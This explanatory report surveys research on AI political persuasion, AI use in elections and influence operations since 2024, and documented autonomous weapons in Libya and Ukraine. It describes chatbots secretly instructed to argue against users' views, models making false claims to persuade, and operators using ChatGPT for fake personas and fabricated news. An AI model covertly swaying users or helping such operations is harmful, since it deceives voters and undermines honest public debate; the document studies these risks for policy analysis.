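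The small effect of personal information is surprising, since people have worried for years about political messages that exploit what a campaign knows about each voter. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. It found no clear benefit from interaction either, whereas in the *Science* experiments a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. This *Science* result is probably more reliable because the sample was very large.

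The effect of training a model to persuade matters more for preparation. Training increased a small open-weight model's effect on people's opinions from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-4o of August 2024. An influence operation therefore doesn't need a frontier model, and a leading developer's safeguards would not stop an operation that used an open-weight model instead.

The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation was the best predictor of how persuasive it was. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This correlation could partly reflect something else that persuasive chatbots do, but a later experiment makes it more convincing that the claims themselves persuade people.

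*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. The models also moved opinions by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. But the AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had since been coached.

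The AI swarms described earlier would lose much of the advantage that AI had over the debaters, because a fake persona can't pass for a person if it answers every comment with 300 words in under a second. But an operator could still run thousands of personas at once.

Persuasion also seems to be improving much more slowly than hacking. The best model in the 2025 experiments moved opinions by 11.8 points, and the models that faced the debaters moved them by about 14. Even that small gain may come from the different issues and longer conversations in the debater experiment. None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026.

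### More claims, more errors

An AI model rated 81% of the claims in the *Science* experiments as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The share fell when Hackenburg and colleagues asked the chatbots for more facts, from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average chatbot in the study.

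The false claims do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on the study, told *Science News* (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). More likely, a model that has to produce many factual claims runs out of good ones and makes false ones.

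The trade-off may also be avoidable. One type of training made models nearly 5 points more accurate without making them less persuasive, and in the contest with debaters some models were more accurate than the human persuaders. But an operator who only wants to persuade has little reason to choose the accurate version, because the audience can't tell the difference. In that contest, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had lied.

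### Conversations about real candidates

Many people have never thought hard about a given policy, so their opinions on it may be easy to change. Their vote for president should be harder to change. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) tested this before elections in three countries.

In the American experiment, more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that this was roughly four times the average effect of advertisements that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Before Canada's federal election and Poland's presidential election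 in 2025, Lin and colleagues found larger shifts, of about 10 points among voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate. Americans may have been harder to persuade because they already knew a lot about Trump.

Accuracy was a problem here too. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both papers, Vargiu and Nai (2025) warn that the chatbots were less accurate when they argued for right-wing positions. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not appear in a real campaign, because the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

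AI conversations aren't four times as persuasive as advertising in general, because the comparison depends heavily on which advertisements one chooses. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with videos on subjects such as immigration and the minimum wage, and found them about equally persuasive. The chatbots used older Claude models. The first of the paper's two experiments used a three-minute video chosen because it had worked well before. The second used ordinary advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, which did at least as well as the chatbot.

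Chen and colleagues also estimated that a chatbot cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting voters into a conversation, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. But they thought a traditional campaign was much easier to expand, since anyone with enough money can buy more advertising.

### Actions, and how fast the effects fade

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already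 did.

This suggests that AI could be more useful for getting sympathisers to act than for converting opponents. But signing a petition takes a minute or two, which is less effort than travelling to a polling station. The canvassers in the contest described above also tried to raise money for Save the Children, a charity their firm had worked for. They persuaded people to give about 7 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group gave, and AI persuaded people to give 21 pence more. Four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor AI had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

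Opinions fade as well:

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 (GPT-4o) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* | More than a month | About a third |
| Chen and colleagues | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 (contest with debaters) | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

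In the longest follow-up, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect of a conversation in the last week of a campaign would have little time to fade, so an operator would do best to reach voters late. Officials would also have less time to discover the operation.

### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

These experiments all presented people with an argument, but Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion by a chatbot that people were using for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other familiar features, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal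 basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users kept a neutral chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The researchers turned one of their questions into a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved that vote by 1 point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could easily be zero. Using a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the researchers barely detected a small effect.

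In most conversations, the biased chatbot had no opportunity to argue its position on basic income. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention. After five weeks only a third of them had seen one, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities. The sentences that named basic income totalled a median of 54 words in a hidden attempt, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose conversations gave the chatbot more opportunities saw over twice as many arguments as those whose conversations gave it few, but they did not change their minds any more.

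Timing explains part of the gap between 1 point and 21, but not most of it. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas some users of the biased chatbot had last seen an argument weeks earlier. If the open conversation's effect faded to 40% of its initial size within a month, as in the *Science* experiments, it would still be about 8 points.

Users were slightly more likely to notice that the biased chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that this would deter a company from biasing its chatbot. But the deterrent looks weak, because these users sent about as many messages as other users and trusted the chatbot about as much. Suspicion might do more to limit the persuasion itself. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT persuaded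 people less when they saw it as politically biased.

This study is the best evidence yet on covert persuasion by a chatbot, although it didn't take place under real-world conditions. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, and participants knew they were in a study. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect an attempt to sway a prominent election to have even less effect. On the other hand, they deliberately restrained their chatbot and didn't train the underlying models to be more persuasive.

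### The arithmetic of reach

If a hypothetical conversation raised a candidate's support by 10 points among the voters who took part, and 1% of voters did, support across the electorate would rise by 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 points, the same as in the earlier example of a 2-point effect on one voter in twenty. If only 40% of the effect lasted until polling day, the rise would be 0.04 points.

Campaigns that text voters can realistically expect about 1% of them to have a conversation with an AI. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that messages to over a million voters in Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court race led to more than 10,000 AI conversations. In OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026), a partner at one texting company says that 5–10% of people reply and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more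 texts, which would mean that 0.5–2% of the people contacted have a long conversation. His company sells this service, so the true figures may be lower.

A campaign can increase its reach much more than its persuasiveness. The most persuasive combination in the *Science* experiments was an estimated 1.7 times as effective as the average one, which would raise the illustrative 0.1 point to 0.17. Getting 10% of voters to take part would raise it to 1 point, even if the AI were no more persuasive. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that this holds generally, because popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average.

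Even a weak message can have an effect if enough people see it. According to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds*, ordinary campaign texts raised turnout in the 2018 midterm elections by 0.25 points among the people who received them. Raising turnout is different from persuading voters, and it only helps a candidate if the texts go to supporters. But the texts had this effect even though they take seconds to read and recipients didn't have to argue with anyone.

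A shift of 0.1 points would not change the winner of most elections, but it could have changed the winner of the 2000 US presidential election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly 6 million. A shift of 0.1 points there would have meant about 6,000 people changing their vote, and even 0.04 points would have meant about 2,400, more than enough to reverse the result. An operator could not have known in advance that Florida would be that close, so it would probably have had to work in several states at once. A covert operation could decide who governs a country without being very persuasive, but only in an extremely close race and with some luck in choosing where to act.

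### Would voters listen?

Researchers who doubt that AI will sway elections usually point to the difficulty of getting people's attention. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that this is harder than persuading them. The experiments largely avoid this problem by paying participants. In the *Science* experiments, people could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but most continued, so money does not explain all of their interest. However, they had already chosen to take part in a study, which someone who ignores political texts would probably not do.

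Rival campaigns can also use the same tools. In the American experiment, chatbots moved voters towards both Harris and Trump, so if both sides reached similar numbers of people, much of the effect would cancel out, unless one side had far more money or a better model. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that nobody has found evidence of these large effects outside experiments, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. This is evidence against very large effects, but weaker evidence against small ones, since a shift of a tenth of a point would be almost impossible to detect in an election result.

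The argument about attention is weaker for chatbots that people already use. About half of American adults use them, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that 10–15% of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections. These people ask the questions themselves, so nobody has to win their attention.

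Velez and colleagues reply that such conversations are rare, citing Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026. Elections and voting made up only 0.51% of American conversations with Claude that week, and requests for a voting recommendation about 0.01%. But a small share of conversations can still involve many voters. At the 0.51% rate, someone who has ten conversations a week over a ten-week campaign would have one about the election roughly half the time. However, the people who ask may be unusually interested in politics, and so harder to persuade.

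A company that secretly biased its own chatbot would therefore have far greater reach than a campaign sending texts. If a quarter of voters used the chatbot, and it moved the average user by 1 point, as in Velez and colleagues' imaginary vote, the electorate would move by a quarter of a point. That is two and a half times the illustrative figure for a texting campaign, although the 1 point is uncertain and comes from an issue on which people are easier to persuade than in a presidential vote. Rivals would also find it harder to respond, because they would not know the chatbot was arguing against them and could not add their own arguments to it.

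## AI in real elections and influence operations

Laboratory experiments show how a persuasive AI affects people who agree to listen to it, while elections since 2024 show how campaigns and governments have used the technology. Most of this use has been open campaigning, such as an AI-made advertisement that names the party behind it. A campaign may also release a fake video that shows an opponent saying invented words, without telling viewers that it is fake, but the opponent can usually find out and respond. An influence operation also hides who is speaking, so it comes closest to the extreme harm of a covert effort deciding who governs.

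### The 2024 elections

Researchers who studied elections afterwards found much less disruption from AI than experts had predicted. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalls warnings that the 2024 US presidential election would be the "first AI election", with deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud flooding the country. According to Vice, Britain's Alan Turing Institute found almost no evidence that AI had affected the elections it studied. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world for *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). They found that half involved no intent to deceive, and thought people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

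Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election-year misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms. Meta has an interest in a low figure, and fact-checkers can count only the fakes they recognise. But Loreben Tuquero, who covers AI for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, similarly told Capital News Service (2026) that most misinformation in 2024 was text, because AI-made images and video generally didn't look real enough. If she is right, 2024 is a poor guide to later elections, because AI video has improved greatly since then.

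Some of the best-known uses of AI in elections were hardly meant to fool anyone. NPR (2024) reported that Indonesia's Golkar party used AI to show Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsing its candidates. The deception was clearer in New Hampshire in January 2024, when a political consultant sent thousands of voters a recorded call that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the primary. Reporters exposed the call within days, and Biden won easily.

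### Romania's annulled vote

Romania's presidential election is the most serious case from 2024, and people often cite it as proof that AI can steal an election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider whom most polls had put in single figures, won the first round on 24 November with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

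The evidence of coordinated promotion is fairly good. Intelligence documents that the president declassified describe about 25,000 TikTok accounts that suddenly became very active in the two weeks before the vote, as well as payments to influencers who did not label their posts as political advertising. It is less clear who was responsible. The documents point towards a foreign state and compare the methods with Russia's, but the Romanian news site Snoop later reported that the governing National Liberal Party had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. The party denied intending to help him.

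The evidence about AI is much weaker. The court referred to the undisclosed use of digital technologies and AI in the campaign, but neither its ruling nor the declassified documents established how much AI contributed. Paid influencers and coordinated accounts existed long before chatbots. TikTok does use machine learning to choose which videos to recommend, but it does that for all kinds of videos.

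Nobody has shown how many votes the promotion won for Georgescu, either. Many of his voters may simply have been angry with the main parties. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone. Officials later barred Georgescu from the rerun, which Nicușor Dan won in May 2025. A covert operation may have come close to deciding a presidential election, but the case is better evidence of the effect of coordinated promotion than of what AI adds to it.

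### Operations that developers and governments have exposed

OpenAI published its first detailed account of influence operations in May 2024. Its investigator Ben Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped the operators write more and translate better, but did not solve their main problem, which was getting the material in front of people in a credible way. One operation, from Israel, used AI to write articles and comments for Facebook, Instagram and X, and to invent biographies for fake accounts.

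OpenAI rated the reach of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo had devised earlier. It runs from 1, for an operation confined to one community on one platform, to 6, for one that provokes a policy response or another concrete action. None of OpenAI's first five cases scored above 2. The scale doesn't measure persuasion, but an operation that reaches almost nobody can't persuade many people.

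An Iranian operation later that year also had difficulty attracting engagement. OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024) traced the operation's articles on the American and British elections to five websites, and its comments to more than a dozen fake personas on X and one on Instagram. Most of the posts that OpenAI found had few or no likes or shares.

Operators have since tried to reach audiences that other people had built. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes fake personas, posing as Americans and Chinese immigrants, that encouraged an influencer's criticism of the United States. The operators also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several platforms. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced a ban on accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

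In the autumn, Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 fabricated news stories, which they tried to place in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the Clemson University researcher Darren Linvill as saying that some outlets published them. A real newspaper already has readers, so placing stories there partly solves the problem that Nimmo described. But we can't tell from the number of stories how many people read them, let alone how many changed their minds.

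Influence operations banned from an AI service sometimes return. A Russian operation that OpenAI had exposed in October 2024 was back a year later with material aimed at Africa and the United Kingdom. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) reports that the operation was also making videos with other companies' AI tools, which OpenAI cannot monitor directly. OpenAI can also find it hard to recognise abuse on its own service. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that requests to translate a text or build a website may be innocent or part of an operation, depending on the context.

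In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it was acting against 968 X accounts belonging to a Russian network that had used AI-assisted software to create fictitious Americans. In the last weeks of that year's election campaign, American agencies also blamed Russia for fake videos about voting in Pennsylvania and Georgia. At least some of those videos used scenes staged with actors, which did not require AI.

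One of the few measurements of an influence operation's reach comes from Moldova. Before the parliamentary election in September 2025, an undercover BBC reporter joined a network that paid people to post pro-Russian propaganda and told them to write it with ChatGPT. The BBC found at least 90 TikTok accounts whose videos had gathered more than 23 million views since January, in a country of about 2.4 million people. That figure overstates how many Moldovans saw the videos, because one person can account for many views and some viewers were probably abroad. The governing pro-European party kept its majority. As in Romania, the network relied on real people, with AI doing some of their writing.

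### The 2026 American midterms

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-made advertisements in the November 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to an article from Poynter, a journalism institute, cited in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, recorded the growth during the year.

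| Wesleyan count | AI-made ads found | Spending on them | Share of ads without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | Not given |
| September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| To 11 October 2026 | 220 | More than $137 million | 73% |

Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) put advertising spending on congressional and governors' races at just under $2 billion by late May, about a hundred times the first figure. That earlier figure also overstates how much of the advertising was synthetic, because it includes everything the campaign spent on showing an ad, whether AI supplied the candidate's whole performance or only a stock shot of a handshake.

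However, the count misses many ads. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that researchers looked for disclaimers, followed news reports and watched for visible signs of AI. These methods easily find ads with disclaimers but may miss convincing ones without them, so the true rate of non-disclosure is probably higher than 73%. In September, undisclosed ads made up 69% of the AI ads but 78% of the spending, or roughly $550,000 each, compared with $350,000 for each ad that disclosed its use of AI.

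In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026) say that some ads lack AI labels partly because state disclosure rules vary. Campaigns may also have a motive to leave the labels off. The polling site FiftyPlusOne describes an experiment, run by a foundation linked to political consultants, in which voters distrusted videos more when they carried an AI disclaimer.

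Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reports that Republican advertisers paid for 81% of the ads in the October count and Democrats for 12%. The Republicans' Senate campaign committee also used AI to analyse data and find small donors, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Such uses raise ordinary questions about privacy and campaign money, but they don't deceive anyone about who is speaking.

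The Texas Senate race had some of the most prominent deepfakes. An ad from the Republican candidate, Ken Paxton, showed an AI-made version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue on God and gender that Talarico never gave. Talarico responded publicly that the ads were lying about him, according to Rogelberg (2026), *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. A Republican committee released another deepfake, in which Talarico read out what appeared to be his own old social media posts. It had a label, but the forensics expert Hany Farid told the California television station KEYT that he missed the small, faint text on first viewing. He also thought that posts affect viewers differently when the candidate seems to be reading them aloud, even if every word is real.

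Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told The Texas Tribune that busy people scrolling quickly often mistake even obvious parody for real footage. But voters could see who had paid for Paxton's ad, and Talarico knew what he had to answer. He won the election. The ad was deceptive, but it was ordinary political manipulation rather than the extreme form.

Talarico's victory is weak evidence that the ads failed. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports heavy Republican losses across the country, so the party that relied most on AI did badly. However, it might have done worse or better without the ads. Earlier in the year, strategists and experts told reporters that the ads appeared to be effective (The Express Tribune, 2026), but they didn't know what would have happened without the ads either.

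### Ireland and Hungary

Three days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a deepfake imitating a national news bulletin showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. A voter who believed it had no reason to vote for her. Connolly denounced it and won with 63% of the vote. Her lead was so large that even a very successful fake would probably not have changed the winner.

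In Hungary, senior politicians published the fakes themselves. Six months before the April 2026 parliamentary election, the prime minister's political director shared an AI-made video in which the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, seemed to promise pension cuts. In February the governing party, Fidesz, released an AI-made video of a little girl waiting for her father, who is then executed in a war. Like the Texan videos, these were negative campaigning by known authors. Magyar's party won the election by a wide margin. The target of the Irish fake also won, but both were far ahead, so their wins are weak evidence about whether fakes can change an election result.

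### The liar's dividend

Fakes can also do harm by making real evidence easier to deny, an effect the American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the "liar's dividend". Suppose a politician claims that a real, damaging recording was made with AI. Voters are more likely to give the politician the benefit of the doubt if they think half of such recordings are fake than if they think one in a hundred is. The politician can benefit without using AI, as long as the public has heard a lot about deepfakes.

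Donald Trump has more than once claimed that AI was used to fake events. In August 2024 he falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent a crowd at a Detroit airport, although thousands of people and many news cameras had been there. A year later he dismissed a video of someone throwing a bag from a White House window as AI-made, after his own press office had indicated it was real. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI.

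Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested such denials on more than 15,000 American adults for *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). Politicians who called a true scandal misinformation regained some support when voters had only read about the scandal, but little when voters had seen it on video. The researchers ran these experiments before convincing AI video was widely available, so video may no longer offer the same protection against false denials.

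Voters have few good ways to check whether content is AI-made. A Pew survey that Capital News Service cites found that more than half of Americans lacked confidence in their ability to detect it. Asking a chatbot doesn't help much. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had produced the material themselves.

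Travis Ridout, one of the Wesleyan project's directors, told Rogelberg that some voters are tempted to stop believing anything. Such distrust would make it harder to expose a real influence operation, or real fraud at a polling station. Nobody has measured how much it has changed an election, and politicians were dismissing true reports as lies long before AI.

### Were the fears inflated?

Most influence operations exposed since 2024 had small audiences, and the best-known fakes did not stop their targets from winning. This may mean that people overestimated the danger, or that investigators mainly catch the clumsy operations while successful ones remain hidden. Either explanation would produce a public record full of failures, so that record alone cannot show which is right.

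An election result can't separate the effect of AI ads from other influences on the vote, because researchers can't observe the same Texas election without the ads. Campaigns also spend most where they expect a close race, so comparing places with many AI ads to places with few would confuse the effect of the ads with the reasons campaigns bought them. Small effects are especially hard to detect. To reliably detect a shift of 0.1 points in an evenly divided electorate, a researcher would need about 4 million voters who had seen the material and 4 million similar voters who had not, whereas an ordinary poll surveys about 1,000 people.

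Researchers have also lost access to data. X ended free access for researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how posts spread, three months before the 2024 US election. European law now lets approved researchers request data from large platforms, but the United States has no equivalent. The US government disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence in 2025, so fewer official disclosures since then would not mean fewer operations.

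A hidden operation that works through public posts has to reach many people to move a national vote, and that leaves traces. Romanian officials described the promotion of Georgescu within two weeks of the vote, though that was too late to prevent it. The existing evidence therefore makes it unlikely that huge operations of this kind have been common. But it is little help in detecting a small shift in a very close race, or a chatbot that influences its users in private.

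Better data could settle part of the argument. For open advertising, campaigns and platforms could create the missing control group by withholding some political messages from randomly chosen areas, then comparing turnout or votes with other areas. For covert operations, platforms could give researchers records of which accounts saw the material. Twitter's data made it possible to determine this for the Russian campaign of 2016.

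Investigators could estimate how many operations go undetected using a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked. If one team of investigators found 20 operations, another found 15, and 10 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30, of which both teams had missed 5. This works only if the teams search independently, and at present they share leads. Microsoft had already reported some of the Iranian websites that OpenAI investigated in 2024, and Meta then used OpenAI's information to confirm the Instagram account. The estimate would also be too low if some operations were hard for every team to find.

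It would be more revealing to measure the reach of operations exposed late, through defectors, leaked files or court cases. If their audiences are as small as those of the operations investigators routinely catch, the fears were probably inflated. If they are much larger, investigators have been missing the important operations.

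## Autonomous weapons in war: what is documented

Drones are destroying vehicles and killing people in several wars, so nobody doubts that they have an effect, whereas many people doubt that influence operations do. The dispute is about whether a person or the drone itself chose the target. The wreckage of a lorry can look the same whether the drone selected it or a soldier steered the drone into it.

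### Degrees of autonomy

| Degree | What a person decides | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | The target, and the steering until impact | No |
| Pre-set route | The place to strike | No |
| Automatic final guidance | The target, before the drone steers itself in | No |
| Selection within an area | The area, the type of target and the time of launch | Yes |
| Coordinated group | Anything from each target to only the area | Only if the group also selects targets |

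Most confusion about autonomous weapons in Ukraine comes from mixing up final guidance with target selection. In final guidance, the operator marks an object on a screen and the drone steers itself to it. Even if jamming cuts the radio link before impact, a person has already chosen the target. "Autonomous" can also refer to navigation alone, as when a drone flies itself to coordinates that someone entered before launch.

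Drone makers treat these degrees of autonomy as stages of a single plan. According to UNITED24 Media, the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law has a five-stage roadmap that starts with final guidance and ends with drones that take off, land and swarm by themselves.

### Weapons that have long fired by themselves

Automatic missile defences on warships already count as autonomous weapons. Once the crew of an American ship switches its Phalanx gun to automatic mode, the gun fires without a command for each shot. The crew can stop it, but they do not choose which missiles it fires at.

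Israel's Harpy, developed in the 1980s, is an offensive autonomous weapon. It can circle over an area for up to nine hours, searching for signals from air-defence radars, and dives onto any radar it finds. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's case study for the ICRC's online casebook, reprints an article from The Verge noting that a broad definition of autonomous weapons would include even land mines.

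In an August 2021 statement to governments, which the case study also reprints, the ICRC said that armed forces were then mostly using autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for short periods, under close supervision and in places without civilians. Using them over wide areas, among civilians or against people would be more worrying.

### Libya in 2020

The claim that a drone has already hunted people by itself comes from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored an arms embargo. One paragraph of its 548-page report describes how forces of the UN-backed government pursued General Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had attacked the troops and their convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that dives onto its target.

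The word "or" leaves open which weapons made the attacks. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, but it did not describe a particular attack in which this happened or state that the weapons had killed anyone. In the panel's next paragraph, "significant casualties" refers to the air-defence systems of Haftar's forces, though The Verge took it to mean the forces themselves.

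Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) acknowledged that any deaths were unconfirmed, but said the panel had implied that soldiers probably died. The panel was poorly placed to know whether they had. Theatrum Belli, a French military website, points out that the fighting and the pandemic led the panel to gather most of its evidence from a distance, through testimony and social media. Without intercepted radio signals, it could hardly have established that no operator was in control.

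Turkey's head of defence procurement, Ismail Demir, denied that the drones could attack in this way, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. The chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, said that an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack, according to EurAsian Times. But STM had advertised the drone's use of machine learning against targets including people. The company had a commercial reason to advertise autonomy and a legal and political reason to deny that it had been used.

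There is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, weak evidence that it chose targets there, and almost no evidence that it killed anyone by itself. The panel's list of arms transfers also includes a Harpy, which is autonomous by design, but does not show whether anyone launched it.

### Guidance that survives jamming

In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and thousands of drones have crashed as a result. Final guidance is mainly a response to this jamming. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, dates the large-scale use of final guidance to 2025 for short-range attack drones and 2026 for longer-range ones.

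*Ukranian Drones*, a press report posted online, describes a 2025 attack in which a Ukrainian crew aimed a Bumblebee drone at a building and switched it to AI control. The drone lost its connection on the way down but still hit the wall, and a second drone filmed the impact. The crew had chosen the building, but no person was controlling the drone when it struck.

The best figure on scale comes from *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026), an article for the defence publisher Janes. In July 2026 the two companies began delivering 50,000 short-range drones with automated guidance on the final approach to the target. Germany paid for them. The operator designates the target, so these are not autonomous weapons. The order is also small compared with the millions of short-range drones Ukraine makes each year. If Ukraine makes 2 million,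 the order equals 2.5% of that.

In a 2025 CSIS report, Kateryna Bondar estimated that this kind of autonomy raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At those rates, a unit would need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten. RBC-Ukraine, citing *Le Monde*, reported that the first ten test launches of The Fourth Law's system all hit. A system with a 74% success rate would hit ten times in a row about one time in twenty, so the test result is consistent with Bondar's estimate.

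These rates probably depend heavily on the target and the weather. In 2025 Euromaidan Press reported that Ukraine's AI drones couldn't reliably hit moving targets. Auterion told Janes in 2026 that its system can track moving targets, but gave no success rate.

AI plays a smaller role in shooting down drones. SkyFall, a Ukrainian manufacturer, counted dozens of AI-assisted hits on Shahed-type attack drones between November 2025 and June 2026, among thousands of interceptions overall, according to a press report reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2026).

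### Drones that may have chosen their own targets

The earliest Ukrainian claim comes from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, a drone maker, who told *New Scientist* in June 2026 that drones near Bakhmut had lost contact with their operators, as expected, then searched for targets and attacked them. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, reports that people later found destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers in the area. It dates the trial to about two years earlier, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. The main counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, so some of the details may be unreliable. According to Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), Kokhanovskyi called it a test that was never adopted more widely. He supplied the technology, and nobody outside the project has published evidence that confirms his account.

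A Russian attack on 6 July 2026 is better documented. A drone exploded at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation that drew on Ukrainian officials and experts who had examined the wreckage. They believed that someone had sent the drone to the petrol station and that it then selected a target there, probably propane tanks. The drone hit a wall before reaching its target.

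As evidence, the investigators noted that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and that none of the group of about six was transmitting. Each contained a small commercial computer made by Nvidia. It was not encrypted, so experts could read its code, which they said showed the types of target it could recognise.

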